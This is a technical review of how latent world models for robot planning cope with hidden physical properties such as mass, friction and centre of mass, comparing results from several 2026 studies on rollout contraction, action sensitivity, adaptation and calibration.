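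The paper's model, also called LeHami, rules out such merging by design. Its latent state has a position-like half and a momentum-like half, and a learned energy function determines how each changes the other. The resulting step preserves volume, so a set of latent states can shrink in one direction only if it stretches in another.

The paper measures contraction as the distance between two imagined rollouts divided by the distance between the latent states of the true frames at the same time. A ratio below 1 means the rollouts have moved too close together. The table compares LeHami with a transformer predictor that uses the same encoder and latent state, and with a version of LeWM that learns its own latent state from three frames. Each cell gives the results in that order.

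| System | Distance ratio | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Free pendulum | 1.03 / 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 1.31 / 0.50 |
| Driven pendulum | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.08 / 0.64 |
| Mass on a spring | 1.10 / 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.02 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 1.50 / 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.42 / 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Cart and pole | 1.33 / 0.63 / 0.93 | 1.04 / 1.10 / 0.20 |

The ratios are for 30 steps on the pendulums, 50 on the spring and 70 on the other two systems. The position errors are for 50 steps on the spring and 70 on all the others, and their units differ between systems.

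The transformer's rollouts contract on all five systems. On the spring, the resulting lack of variation in its predictions accounts for 83 percent of the squared position error. On the other four systems, most of the error comes from rollouts that run ahead of or behind the real motion. LeHami's rollouts do not merge, but on the orbiting bodies they spread too far apart and are less accurate than the transformer's. LeWM has no built-in protection against contraction, but with three frames it keeps the distances between rollouts nearly right and has the lowest position error on every system.

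Preserving volume prevents one kind of failure but doesn't make the predictions correct. LeHami preserves volume just as exactly before training, when its weights are random. The constraint is also wrong for friction. Two boxes that start at different speeds both come to rest, so their true states move closer together. *LeHami* lists heavy friction among the cases its predictor can't model.

In the driven pendulum, the mass varied between episodes and was visible in the size of the bob. After 70 imagined steps, a linear probe could still recover the mass from every model's latent state with an R² of at least 0.97, even when the rollouts contracted. Information about a fixed property can therefore survive a long rollout once the encoder has captured it. The experiment did not test whether the models can infer a mass that the image doesn't show, or whether the predicted motion depends correctly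 on the mass.

### Conservation over thousands of steps

A model given a physical constraint may not obey it, and the discrepancy grows with the length of the rollout. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict one step of the motion of three bodies under gravity, then ran them for 2,000 steps. One network's training loss strongly penalized energy errors, and another network used a volume-preserving step like LeHami's.

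| Energy error after | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | 1.1% | 33% | over 11,000% |
| Volume-preserving step | 40% | 270% | 710% |

The penalty trained the first network to conserve energy very well over short spans, but nothing enforced this during the rollout, and the small errors eventually grew out of control. The volume-preserving step kept the error bounded, although 710 percent is still a large error. This step conserves a quantity close to the energy function that the network learned, which differs from the true energy.

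A stable rollout can still follow the wrong physical law. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of gravity so that the bodies should repel each other. The volume-preserving network received the new value as an input but kept predicting motion closer to attraction. It had trained only on attraction, and nothing in its design determined how the forces should change with that input. A robot's model could fail in the same way by predicting smooth, stable slides that do not change with friction.

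### Changing one action

A planner compares actions, so how the imagined motion changes with the action also matters. Ordinary training doesn't test this directly. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that the training loss covers only the action the robot took. A model can keep this loss low by continuing the visible motion, even if it hardly responds to the action.

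Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure the response by changing the first action of a sequence and keeping the rest. Their action perturbation score resembles the relative error from PokeWorld, but without the squares. With Δ for the true difference in outcome and Δ̂ for the predicted one, it is

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

averaged over many trials, with more weight on those where the true difference is large. Again, 0 is perfect and a model that ignores the change scores 1. If the change moves a cube 10 mm further and the model predicts 25 mm, the score is 1.5, which is worse than ignoring the change.

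Gaggar and colleagues used released TD-MPC2 models for two robot-arm tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They retrained only the predictor, using 100,000 steps of one of three kinds of data, and froze everything else. The results therefore describe TD-MPC2's latent space with retrained predictors. A linear probe converted the latent states into the positions of the gripper and the object. Because the probe makes errors, even perfect latent predictions would not give an error of 0.

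| Predictor trained on | Push, 5 steps | Push, 10 steps | Peg, 5 steps | Peg, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| Demonstrations with noisy actions | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 2.28 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| *Perfect latent predictions* | *0.37* | *0.37* | *0.19* | *0.20* |

After ten steps, all but one of the scores are above 1, usually because the predicted response is two to five times too large. Noisy actions helped most on the peg task, where over five steps they lowered the error in the predicted positions by about a fifth and the AP score by nearly half. This improvement fits the theoretical result that a model can learn the effect of actions only if they vary in the same state. But noise made the ten-step score on the push task worse.

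Other models respond too weakly to actions. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, trained small JEPA models on a simulation of soft objects and tested them by changing only the action. In 41.5 percent of cases the next image was identical because the object had moved by much less than a pixel. No model could learn the action's effect from such images. But even where the effect was clearly visible, the predictor's response was typically only 7 percent as large as the real change in the latent state in one training run and 15 percent in another. Changing the current latent state by a matching amount altered the predictions far more, so the weakness was specific to the action input. Subramanian also tried to read the objects' stiffness and did little better than chance, even from the simulator's complete mechanical state,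 because the actions had not revealed it. The models therefore had no information about stiffness to encode.

A model can get a good AP score without accounting for mass, just as it can get a good relative error in PokeWorld. For each newton-second of extra push, the light box gains 2 m/s and the heavy one 1 m/s. A model that ignores mass and predicts 1.5 m/s for both is wrong by 0.5 m/s for each box. Its weighted AP is 0.33, which is better than that of any trained predictor in the table.

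## Planning when the physics changes

A planner that ignores mass can still rank many pushes correctly, so errors in predicted motion don't show how much ignoring mass hurts the robot's performance. A more direct test is to change a hidden property after training and count how often the robot still succeeds. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a real arm that pushes a box. The arm's success rate fell from 86.7 percent to zero.

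### A hidden weight in a box

The Franka Panda arm had to push the box forward with its closed gripper. A trial succeeded if the box stayed within about 25 degrees of its starting orientation and at least half of it crossed a goal marker, which took a push of about 8 cm.

*DUET-DINO* (Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues, 2026) introduced the world model, a variant of V-JEPA 2-AC with two cameras, one beside the table and one on the robot's wrist. A frozen image encoder turns each view into 196 feature vectors, and a predictor computes how an action changes them. The planner uses CEM to search only one step ahead. The robot executes the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. After each action, it takes new images and replans.

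With an ordinary box, 26 of 30 trials succeeded. Suliga and colleagues then put a weight inside the box, where it was not visible in the images, to move the centre of mass to the right. None of those 30 trials succeeded. In a third condition, they laid a cloth, visible in the images, under half of the track so that friction differed between the two sides of the box. One of those 30 trials succeeded.

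The weighted box's centre of mass is to the right of its middle, so a push through the middle moves the left side ahead and turns the box to the right. Uneven friction also turns the box. In both conditions, the robot would have to push off-centre to keep the box straight.

Replanning probably didn't help because the further the box turns, the more strongly the push turns it. Suppose the gripper pushes straight ahead against the rear face, and the centre of mass lies 5 cm in front of the contact point and 2 cm to its right. Once the box has turned by 25 degrees, the centre of mass is 3.9 cm to the right of the line of the push, so the same push exerts nearly twice the torque. Each new plan also starts from the same wrong prediction about where to push.

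This failure doesn't show that the model is unable to represent a centre of mass, because the property wasn't recoverable from its input. In Suliga and colleagues' formulation, the prediction depends on the current pair of images, the arm's pose and the action, none of which reveals the weight.

Controllers without a world model can have the same weakness. In a simulated version of the task, Suliga and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations and generates actions from images without predicting their results. When the centre of mass moved, its success rate fell from 96 percent to zero, and the world model's fell from 85.3 percent to zero. A controller that has learned to push ordinary boxes can't adjust where it pushes if it receives no information about the weight.

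### Two corrections to a frozen predictor

Suliga and colleagues restored most of the lost performance by adding small trainable networks to the predictor, whose original weights stayed frozen. One set of networks works inside the predictor. At two points in each of its layers, an adapter A changes the internal activations h:

h′ = h + A(h)

Each adapter squeezes 1,024 numbers down to 128 and expands them again. The other correction works on the predictor's output. A network R adjusts each predicted feature vector ẑ:

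z̃ = ẑ + R(ẑ)

R doesn't receive the action or the previous state, so by itself it can't learn directly how the effect of a push has changed. The added networks together have 29 million parameters, about 4.5 percent as many as the frozen predictor. They output zero before training, so the corrected model starts out identical to the original.

The robot then attempted the task three times and trained the corrections after each attempt. On the real arm, the three attempts produced only 24 frames in total. The training signal was the difference between the predicted and observed next latent state, without rewards or measurements of weight or friction. Each round trained the inner adapters for 25 steps, froze them, and then trained the output correction for another 25.

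The table compares this method with fine-tuning the model and with LoRA, a common technique that adds small trainable changes to existing weights.

| Correction | Shifted weight, simulation | Shifted weight, real arm | Cloth, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 20% | 100% |
| LoRA | 33% | 30% | 67% |
| Output correction only | 24% | not tested | not tested |
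| Both sites, trained together | 44% | 80% | 90% |
| Both sites, trained in turn | 57% | 90% | 100% |

The robot often moved in the right direction but unsteadily with only the inner adapters, and moved more consistently but sometimes in the wrong direction with only the output correction. This may explain why the combination works better, at least for the shifted weight. For the cloth, ordinary fine-tuning did just as well. Each real-arm figure comes from 30 trials, so the true rate for the result reported as 90 percent could be between about 73 and 98 percent. In simulation, results also varied between repetitions of the adaptation, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

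### The part of the error that matters

To find out what the corrections had learned, Suliga and colleagues trained another set on three episodes with the ordinary box. On 306 held-out simulated episodes, these corrections reduced error 95.3 percent as much as those trained on the box with the shifted weight in the side view, and 71.7 percent as much in the wrist view. But when the robot used them to push the weighted box, it succeeded in only 6 percent of trials, compared with 72 percent with the corrections trained on that box.

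So most of the improvement in prediction came from fixing a general mismatch between the pretrained model and this scene, which had little to do with the weight. The rest, about 5 percent of the reduction in error in the side view and 28 percent in the wrist view, seems to have made most of the difference to the push. The side-view error is averaged over 196 feature vectors, and the box turns only slightly in a quarter-second step, so predicting the turn wrongly adds little to the average. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) likewise found that LeWM's prediction error on Push-T correlated poorly with planning success, although the changes it tested were mostly visual.

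The figures of 6 and 72 percent each come from one adaptation, with 50 trials. Over three adaptations, the corrections for the shifted weight averaged 57 percent, so the gap is still wide.

A successful correction is weak evidence that the model has learned about centres of mass in general. With the corrections for the weighted box, success on the ordinary box fell from 85.3 to 54 percent. Corrections trained in simulation never succeeded on the real arm, and those trained on the real arm succeeded at most 10 percent of the time in simulation. The corrections kept working when the colour of the box, the table or the background changed. Suliga and colleagues conclude that each correction is specific to one deployment, and they couldn't identify which physical quantity, if any, it represents. The adapted weights seem to store one fixed way of responding to pushes, much as a model trained only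 on 0.5 kg boxes stores their mass as a constant, so a weight on the left side would probably require new training.

### Calibrating a model with a short clip

A model can also learn from many physical conditions and receive evidence about the present one as an input. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, added such an input to DINO-WM and LeWM. Before planning, the robot interacts with the scene, and an extra encoder g turns a clip C of 12 frames and the corresponding actions into a list of 64 numbers:

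z_phy = g(C)

Luo and colleagues call this list a physics descriptor token. The predictor takes it as input for every prediction, along with the usual recent frames and actions. The encoder computes it once, and the planner can reuse it for every rollout as long as the physics stays the same.

Training requires knowing which episodes share the same physical settings, as did the pairing of episodes in PokeWorld, but it doesn't require the values of any physical property. For each training example, Luo and colleagues take the clip from one episode and the frames to predict from another with the same settings. The clip can show how objects in the second episode respond to actions without revealing that episode's future. The encoder learns to extract this information because it lowers the prediction loss.

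Luo and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, where the varying properties don't change how the scene looks.

- In Push-T, the centre of mass can lie anywhere inside the T-shaped block.
- In Reacher, the two joints of the arm have different amounts of damping, which resists their motion.
- In BeerPong, an arm throws a ball that must bounce off a table into a cup. The energy that the ball loses in the bounce varies.
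- In FetchSlide, an arm strikes a puck, which must come to rest within 3 cm of a target. The puck's mass, its friction with the table and air drag all vary at once.

Each environment has 150 physical settings. Training used 135 of them, and the other 15 provided 75 planning tasks. The next table compares DINO-WM with two extended versions, one that receives the descriptor and one that receives the true physical values. Each cell gives the PSNR of long rollouts in decibels, the overlap (IoU) between predicted and real objects in percent, and the planning success rate.

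| Environment | DINO-WM | With descriptor | With true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 21.9 / 51.5 / 53.3% | 23.8 / 65.1 / 62.7% | 23.4 / 60.9 / 60.0% |
| Reacher | 19.4 / 32.6 / 52.0% | 21.6 / 51.0 / 61.3% | 22.9 / 59.3 / 86.7% |
| BeerPong | 27.4 / 27.7 / 44.0% | 29.5 / 46.3 / 80.0% | 30.3 / 50.3 / 86.7% |
| FetchSlide | 25.7 / 58.6 / 26.7% | 27.9 / 73.8 / 56.0% | 27.7 / 75.8 / 66.7% |

The difference between the first and last columns is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost when the physics information is missing. It is about 43 percentage points in BeerPong, 40 in FetchSlide and 35 in Reacher, but only 7 in Push-T. The descriptor recovers most of the loss in BeerPong and FetchSlide.

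These differences are much larger than chance would explain, but those in Push-T are not. The descriptor raised successes in Push-T from 40 to 47 out of 75. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for this gain runs from about −6 to +25 percentage points. The descriptor beat the true values by only two tasks. Its gain in Reacher, from 39 to 46 tasks, is just as uncertain.

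Image scores poorly track how much the descriptor improves planning success. The descriptor raised PSNR by about 2 dB in every environment, but it raised success by anywhere from 9 to 36 points. In BeerPong, SSIM rose only from 0.993 to 0.995 while success nearly doubled. The ball's IoU was more informative, since it rose from 28 to 46 percent.

A shifted centre of mass harms planning far less in Push-T than in the box experiment. This may be partly because DINO-WM was trained on 135 different centres of mass in Push-T, so its predictions average over them instead of fitting one kind of block. The goals are also close, because each shows the scene only 1.5 seconds later in a recorded episode. A block can't turn very far in that time, and the planner is free to push it from any side.

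### Evidence from before the strike

A longer memory was not a substitute for the clip. Luo and colleagues trained a version of DINO-WM that takes 15 frames instead of three, and it succeeded in 24 percent of FetchSlide tasks, slightly fewer than the original. Planning starts with the puck at rest, so no earlier frames show it sliding, and the model can fill the extra memory only with its own predictions.

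The same version scored best at predicting the next frame from real frames, with a puck IoU of 94.4 percent. Its IoU fell to 51 percent when it had to predict a whole slide from the first image. Once the puck is moving, recent frames show its speed and how quickly it slows down, so the next frame is easy to predict. The planner has to choose the strike before any of this is visible.

In the two single-action tasks, giving the predictor all 12 frames of the clip worked about as well as giving it the descriptor, with full-clip success rates of 82.7 percent in BeerPong and 54.7 percent in FetchSlide. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the evidence in the clip, and the descriptor's main advantage is speed. On Push-T, one search took about 33 seconds with the descriptor and 323 seconds with the full clip.

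In Reacher, the model does much worse with the descriptor than with the true damping values. Another version first estimated the damping from the same clip, using an estimator trained on the true values, and reached only 69 percent. Much of the gap may therefore arise because it is hard to infer two damping values from 12 frames of random motion.

The descriptor contains information about the centre of mass in Push-T. Luo and colleagues computed descriptors for eight new centres of mass, using ten clips for each. Descriptors for neighbouring positions were similar, while those for distant positions pointed in clearly different directions (negative cosine similarity). In Reacher, the descriptor also helped outside the range of damping values used in training. The version given the true values deteriorated sharply there, and in one example its predicted images became almost uniformly blue.

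This evidence is weaker for the three properties in FetchSlide. As in CALIPER, the planner needs only their combined effect on the stopping point, so the descriptor could be useful without separating mass from friction. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a probe can recover each property's value.

Describing the physics to the model is also not enough by itself. On FetchSlide, the descriptor raised LeWM's success only from 17 to 28 percent. In BeerPong, the standard LeWM failed to represent the ball, so a description of how the ball bounces couldn't help. Luo and colleagues switched to a variant that gives small moving objects more weight, and with it the descriptor raised success from 60 to 84 percent.

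### Pushing a wall at different heights

Contact height and friction can change the kind of motion as well as its size. In tests by Thorpe and colleagues, a simulated Franka arm pushes a freestanding wall, which may slide or tip over. A wall of mass m and thickness w starts to slide when the force reaches μmg. A push at height y starts to tip it when the force times y reaches mg times w/2. The wall therefore tips before it slides if

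y > w / (2μ)

A wall 6 cm thick tips instead of sliding when pushed above a certain height, which is 6 cm at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 10 cm at 0.3. A push 8 cm above the floor would tip the wall at the higher friction and slide it at the lower. The wall's mass cancels out, so a heavier wall of the same shape needs more force but tips at the same height.

Thorpe and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC to plan pushes toward a goal image, then executed the plans in a physics simulator. They varied the contact height, and they varied the wall's material without changing how the scene looked. With a high contact point, the planned motion only roughly reproduced the intended result. When they set the wall's material to concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt to the different density and friction.

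These tests only illustrate the problem, because the results are image sequences without success rates. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on recordings of a real arm, so the simulated setting may have caused some of the errors. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with a model given the wall's properties. Without an earlier push in its input, even an ideal model could not have distinguished concrete from another material that looks the same.

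### When replanning helps

A robot that looks again after each action can correct some of these mistakes. Let e be the distance that an object still has to travel, and suppose that every push moves the object r times as far as the model predicts. If each plan aims to cover the whole remaining distance, the distance left after the next push is

e_new = (1 − r) e

The error shrinks only if r is between 0 and 2. If a planner treats the heavy box from the opening example as the light one, r is 1/4 and the box still approaches the mark, but slowly. If it treats the light box as the heavy one, r is 4. With 17 cm to go, the first push then sends the box 51 cm past the mark, and the next leaves it 153 cm short. Replanning makes this error worse unless the new images also lead the model to revise its predictions.

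Luo and colleagues let the robot replan up to twice in the two environments with longer action sequences. The table gives the share of tasks completed by the end of each plan.

| Environment | Model | One plan | Two plans | Three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | DINO-WM | 52% | 76% | 83% |
| Reacher | With descriptor | 61% | 80% | 93% |
| Reacher | With true values | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 53% | 55% | 56% |
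| Push-T | With descriptor | 63% | 67% | 68% |
| Push-T | With true values | 60% | 63% | 64% |

In Reacher, wrong damping mainly changes how far the joints turn, and the next plan can correct the error. With replanning, the success rate of DINO-WM with 15 frames of memory rose from 56 to 96 percent, perhaps because its memory then contained real frames of the arm in motion. In Push-T, replanning helped DINO-WM solve only two more tasks. But the version with the true values also failed more than a third of the tasks, so the hidden centre of mass can't be the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle may be the latent distance to the goal, which Zhang and Li found ranks plans poorly on Push-T.

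Frequent replanning works particularly well in PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball with small forces. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) changed the physics without retraining the model and gave the planner new images after every five actions. With CEM, success was 84 percent under the original physics, 82 percent when the ball had a fifth of its mass, and 76 percent when damping was 20 times as high. With 150 episodes in each condition, even the larger drop could be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's three input frames may also have shown how strongly the ball responded to force. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of frequent replanning.

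Errors of direction are harder to correct. If a robot's movements are turned by an angle θ from the direction the model predicts, a full correction leaves 2 sin(θ/2) times the original error, so the error shrinks only when θ is below 60 degrees. Smaller steps allow larger angles, but beyond 90 degrees every step leads away from the goal. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWM in eight altered environments, including one that rotated the robot's actions in Push-T. Although the planner replanned after every five actions, the average score was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the predictor kept training on new observations, the average reached 0.68. In several examples, the frozen model predicted a higher score for the plan that turned out worse. Most of the alterations changed how commands move the robot, so the result is little evidence about mass or friction, but it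 shows that replanning from new images can't by itself correct a wrong prediction of what actions do.

In the error bounds of *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), the errors from all the steps in a plan add up if the robot executes the plan without encoding new images. If it encodes a new image after every step, only the latest error remains. A wrong mass or centre of mass produces a new error at every step, so encoding images more often keeps errors from accumulating but doesn't remove their cause.

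How often a robot has to replan depends on how strongly the task magnifies small deviations. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound in which the performance lost by following an old plan grows with the model's accumulated error and with this sensitivity. The growth can be exponential. If each step enlarges a deviation by 20 percent, it is about six times as large after ten steps. Opening a door is sensitive near the hinge, where a small movement of the hand turns the door a long way. Cheng and colleagues replanned more often in such phases and less often elsewhere. On a real Franka arm, this method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when the arm replanned at every step, and needed over 80 percent fewer model predictions.

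### Tasks with a single attempt

Hidden properties matter most when the robot can't correct an action after seeing its result. After a strike or a throw, the robot can no longer control the object. BeerPong and FetchSlide allow only one such action, and DINO-WM without the clip failed more than half of the tasks in these environments.

Small physical differences are enough to cause these failures. In FetchSlide, the friction coefficient ranges only from 0.0305 to 0.0435. Without drag, a puck that starts at 0.7 m/s would slide 82 cm on the slickest table and 57 cm on the roughest, a difference about eight times the permitted error. A thrown ball that hits the table at 2.5 m/s forward and 4 m/s downward lands again about 1.02 m further on if its restitution is 0.5, and about 1.22 m if it is 0.6. The cup's inner radius is 10 cm, so a throw that would land the 0.5 ball in the centre of the cup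 would miss with the 0.6 ball.

A robot pushing a box off-centre can in principle make corrections, but the box can turn further than the robot knows how to straighten. The robot can't undo tipping over a wall or knocking an object off the table. By contrast, a robot that pushes a box slowly with a stiff position controller hardly needs to know the box's total mass.

Slow planning also limits how much replanning can help. Suliga and colleagues report that each control step on their real arm took about 28 seconds, mostly because the planner has to evaluate many actions with a large model. The box stays still between slow pushes, so the arm can wait. But a box that slides freely after a strike stops in a fraction of a second, before the robot can replan. A robot with such a planner has to predict how the box will respond before striking it, for example from a few trial pushes, as in *IMPULSE*.

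## Supplying the missing physics

A robot that can strike an object only once needs information about the object's physical properties beforehand, and researchers have tried several ways of supplying it to the model. These methods also help show whether the model already had the information and could use it. If its predictions improve when it receives information about a property, it previously lacked that information or couldn't use it. A failure to improve is harder to interpret, because the model may already have had the information, or the new information may not have reached the part that makes predictions. To isolate the effect of the added information, the control should have the same architecture and amount of training and differ only in what it receives.

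### Three pushes before the forecast

*IMPULSE* (October 2026) comes closest to this design. Its simulated T-shaped blocks look alike but differ in three hidden properties: the ratio ρ of moment of inertia to mass, the restitution e, and the friction coefficient μ between block and pusher. Moment of inertia is resistance to a change of spin, so ρ is larger when the mass lies further from the centre. The surface under the block has no friction, so the block glides freely after a hit.

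Total mass is not on the list because it has no effect here. The pusher keeps to its planned velocity whatever it hits, like a robot with a stiff position controller. If it strikes without friction at speed V, along a line that passes the block's centre of mass at distance r, the block moves off with speed v and spin ω:

v = (1 + e)V / (1 + r²/ρ), ω = rv/ρ

In a hit at r = 45 pixels with a restitution of 0.5, a block with ρ = 1,200 leaves at 0.56V and one with ρ = 6,000 leaves at 1.12V, but the slower block spins two and a half times as fast. A single hit can therefore reveal both ρ and the restitution e, because the ratio of spin to speed, ω/v, gives ρ, and v then gives e. Friction shows up as sideways velocity.

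Before each forecast, the pusher strikes the block three times off-centre, and the program records noisy tracks of the block's position and angle. From each track, it estimates the block's forward, sideways and angular velocity after the hit. It then uses the contact equations to calculate the probability of each of about half a million combinations of ρ, e and μ. It summarises the result in eight numbers: the expected forward, sideways and angular response at two distances from the centre, plus two measures of uncertainty. This step has no trained parameters.

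The predictor receives two frames from before a new push, the block's approximate starting pose, and the pusher's planned motion. It predicts the features that a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder will compute up to one second after the push starts. Jin and Chou trained this small predictor from scratch on 2,048 blocks using V-JEPA 2-AC's code, so their results are for this predictor, not the released V-JEPA 2-AC. In the control, the same network receives zeros in place of the eight numbers.

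They fixed the analysis and sealed the trained models before generating 512 new blocks for the test. With the summary, the one-second forecast error fell by 11.6 percent at the checkpoint with the lowest validation error and by 12.8 percent at the end of training. It fell in all eight training runs. For 128 further blocks with physics outside the training range, the error fell by 11.7 to 14.0 percent.

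The timing also fits a physical explanation. The summary made no difference to the error 0.2 seconds after the start, when the pusher had only just reached most of the blocks, but lowered it by 8.8 percent at 0.5 seconds.

### The information ladder

The summary can help only as much as its contents allow, and Jin and Chou derived an ordering of these limits. Let C be what the control receives, R the record of the trial pushes, m any summary computed from R, θ the true physical parameters, P the block's true future poses, and Y the features to predict. For any information Z, the lowest possible mean squared error is

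ε(Z) = E‖Y − E[Y | Z]‖²

The information ladder states that

ε(C) ≥ ε(C, m) ≥ ε(C, θ) ≥ ε(C, P)

It assumes that the trial pushes are informative about the new push only through θ, and that θ affects the features only through the block's motion.

The proof uses the fact that extra information never raises the lowest possible error. By the law of total variance, adding W to Z lowers this error by E‖E[Y | Z, W] − E[Y | Z]‖², which can't be negative because it is the mean of a squared length. Setting Z = C and W = m gives the first inequality.

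For the second, m is a function of R, so the full record is at least as useful as the summary and ε(C, m) ≥ ε(C, R). Adding θ gives ε(C, R) ≥ ε(C, R, θ). Once θ is known, the trial pushes add no information, so ε(C, R, θ) = ε(C, θ).

For the third, adding the poses P gives ε(C, θ) ≥ ε(C, θ, P). Physics changes the images only by moving the block, so θ adds no information once the poses are known. Therefore ε(C, θ, P) = ε(C, P), and ε(C, θ) ≥ ε(C, P).

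For the two boxes in the opening example, the lowest possible mean squared error in predicting the sliding distance is 41 cm² without a trial push. If a noisy trial push identifies the right box nine times out of ten, the error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 12.8², or about 15 cm². Knowing either the mass or where the box will stop reduces it to zero.

In the simulation, the assumption about θ holds because the program draws every block in the same shape and colour. The assumption about the trial pushes holds almost exactly. The only exception is that the tracking noise is the same in the trials and in the new push, so the trials also indicate how reliable the starting pose is.

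### Why the true parameters helped so little

The ladder applies to ideal predictors, and a trained network may perform much worse. Jin and Chou therefore measured each rung by feeding the summary, the true parameters or the true future pose through the same part of the network. A small motion head turns the physical information into predicted poses, which the predictor must then translate into V-JEPA 2 features.

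The experiments compared two pathways for using the predicted pose. The plain pathway gives it to the transformer as additional input. The other adds a Fourier pose head, which computes 1,024 cosines of random combinations of the pose coordinates and uses them to correct the predicted features. The cosines help because the features are a strongly curved function of the block's position and angle. Unlike the Fourier auxiliary head from the two-ball world, this head stays in the model after training.

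The table shows how much each kind of information lowered the error at one second, compared with the same pathway without it. Where there are two figures, there is one for each checkpoint.

| Information supplied | Plain pathway | With Fourier pose head |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of three pushes | 2.7% / 5.0% | 11.6% / 12.8% |
| True ρ, e and μ | 6.9% / 7.8% | 22.9% |
| True future pose | 16.8% / 17.5% | 28.5% / 28.2% |

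With the plain pathway, supplying the true physical parameters lowered the forecast error by less than 8 percent. The better pathway multiplied that gain by 3.2 at one checkpoint and 2.8 at the other. Someone who tested only the plain pathway might therefore have wrongly concluded that hidden physics hardly matters for the forecast.

The improved pathway is still far from ideal. On development data, a simple regression that predicted the features from the true future pose, without any video, had an error of 0.218, while the plain predictor's error was 0.411. The pose therefore determines much of what the predictor has to forecast, but a trained transformer doesn't easily learn to convert pose into features. The summary also roughly halved the motion head's error in the block's position, from 27.5 to 14.2 pixels, a much larger improvement than in the feature error.

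The Bayesian calculation was unnecessary. Giving the motion head 23 raw measurements from the pushes instead lowered the error by 12.5 to 13.0 percent. One push lowered the error by about 8 percent, and five pushes lowered it no more than three did, although the estimate of ρ kept getting more accurate.

These figures are all for forecasts, because Jin and Chou did not test planning. A 12 percent lower feature error may or may not change which push a planner chooses. PhysiCalWorld's descriptor raised planning success on single-action tasks, so a planning benefit is plausible. The setting also favours the summary, which uses the same contact equations as the simulator.

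### Extra training targets

Trial pushes supply evidence at the time of the forecast. Another remedy changes only the training. Researchers add an output network that must predict measured physical quantities from the latent states, which pushes the encoder to retain those quantities, and they remove the network before planning. The choice of quantities determines what the model can gain. Four recent methods built on LeWM or its architecture all use quantities that describe where things are and how they move.

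Yan and colleagues trained PSG-JEPA to predict the robot's joint angles and gripper pose. The model also learns to predict how far each joint has turned between two latent states, given a pair up to three steps apart. None of these targets concerns the object.

*PhyLatent* includes the object in its prediction targets. For the Cube task, these are 28 numbers, including the cube's position and orientation, the arm's joint angles and velocities, and whether the gripper is touching something. The model has to predict them from both encoded and imagined latent states. Four further loss terms serve purposes such as making the latent states less sensitive to lighting and colour, or keeping the predicted results of different actions distinct.

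*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a state target, which covers each task's full physical state, with inverse dynamics, which means inferring the action that led from one latent state to the next.

In JEPA-x, Wen and colleagues use the shape, size and pose of every object and the pose and opening of the gripper. They deliberately leave out velocities and contact forces.

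This table gives success rates on Cube, the one task that all four groups used. The baseline is LeWM in every row except state alignment, where it is the same model with inverse dynamics alone. The planners and training differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Added target | What it covers | Baseline | With target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSG-JEPA | robot only | 80.7% | 95.0% |
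| PhyLatent, state target alone | robot and cube | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| State alignment | full task state | 85% | 87% |
| Direct state target in the JEPA-x study | robot and cube, without velocities | 64.9% | 70.2% |
| JEPA-x | robot and cube, without velocities | 64.9% | 78.7% |

Success rose in every row, but no target includes mass, friction, restitution or stiffness. A mass target would not help in this task because the mass never varies. The gains therefore show that a LeWM-style model benefits from a better representation of the visible scene, as it did in the two-ball world when the encoder had left out a ball, but they are not evidence about hidden properties. Tan and colleagues did make a hidden property, stiffness, readable in PokeWorld by making touch a prediction target.

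Inverse dynamics can't teach a network the mass of a box if the network sees only the box's motion. The strength of a push equals the mass times the change in velocity, so if a box sets off at 1 m/s, the push was 0.5 N·s for the light box and 1 N·s for the heavy one. The network can't tell which box it is seeing and can do no better than predict the average push. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), inverse dynamics favours the parts of a scene that the robot controls and discards those it can't. This selects among visible motions and doesn't provide the missing evidence about mass.

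Adding a state target can also lower success on some tasks. In *PhyLatent*, adding only this target raised success on Cube and TwoRoom but lowered it on Reacher, from 82.3 to 67.2 percent, and slightly on Push-T. Using all the loss terms avoided these declines and raised average success across the four tasks from 79.9 to 86.5 percent. Liu and colleagues, however, found that adding the state target to inverse dynamics improved Reacher more than any other task, from 63 to 85 percent.

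Two failed Cube episodes in *PhyLatent* show why one remedy may not be enough. In one, LeWM's planner chose a plan that left the cube 10 cm from the goal over one that would have left it within 1.5 cm. Even with the images each plan actually produced, the encoder placed the worse outcome closer to the goal in latent space, so the error came from the encoder. In the other episode, the encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, but the predictor reversed the order. A more accurate latent state would help in the first episode, but the second also needs a better forecast.

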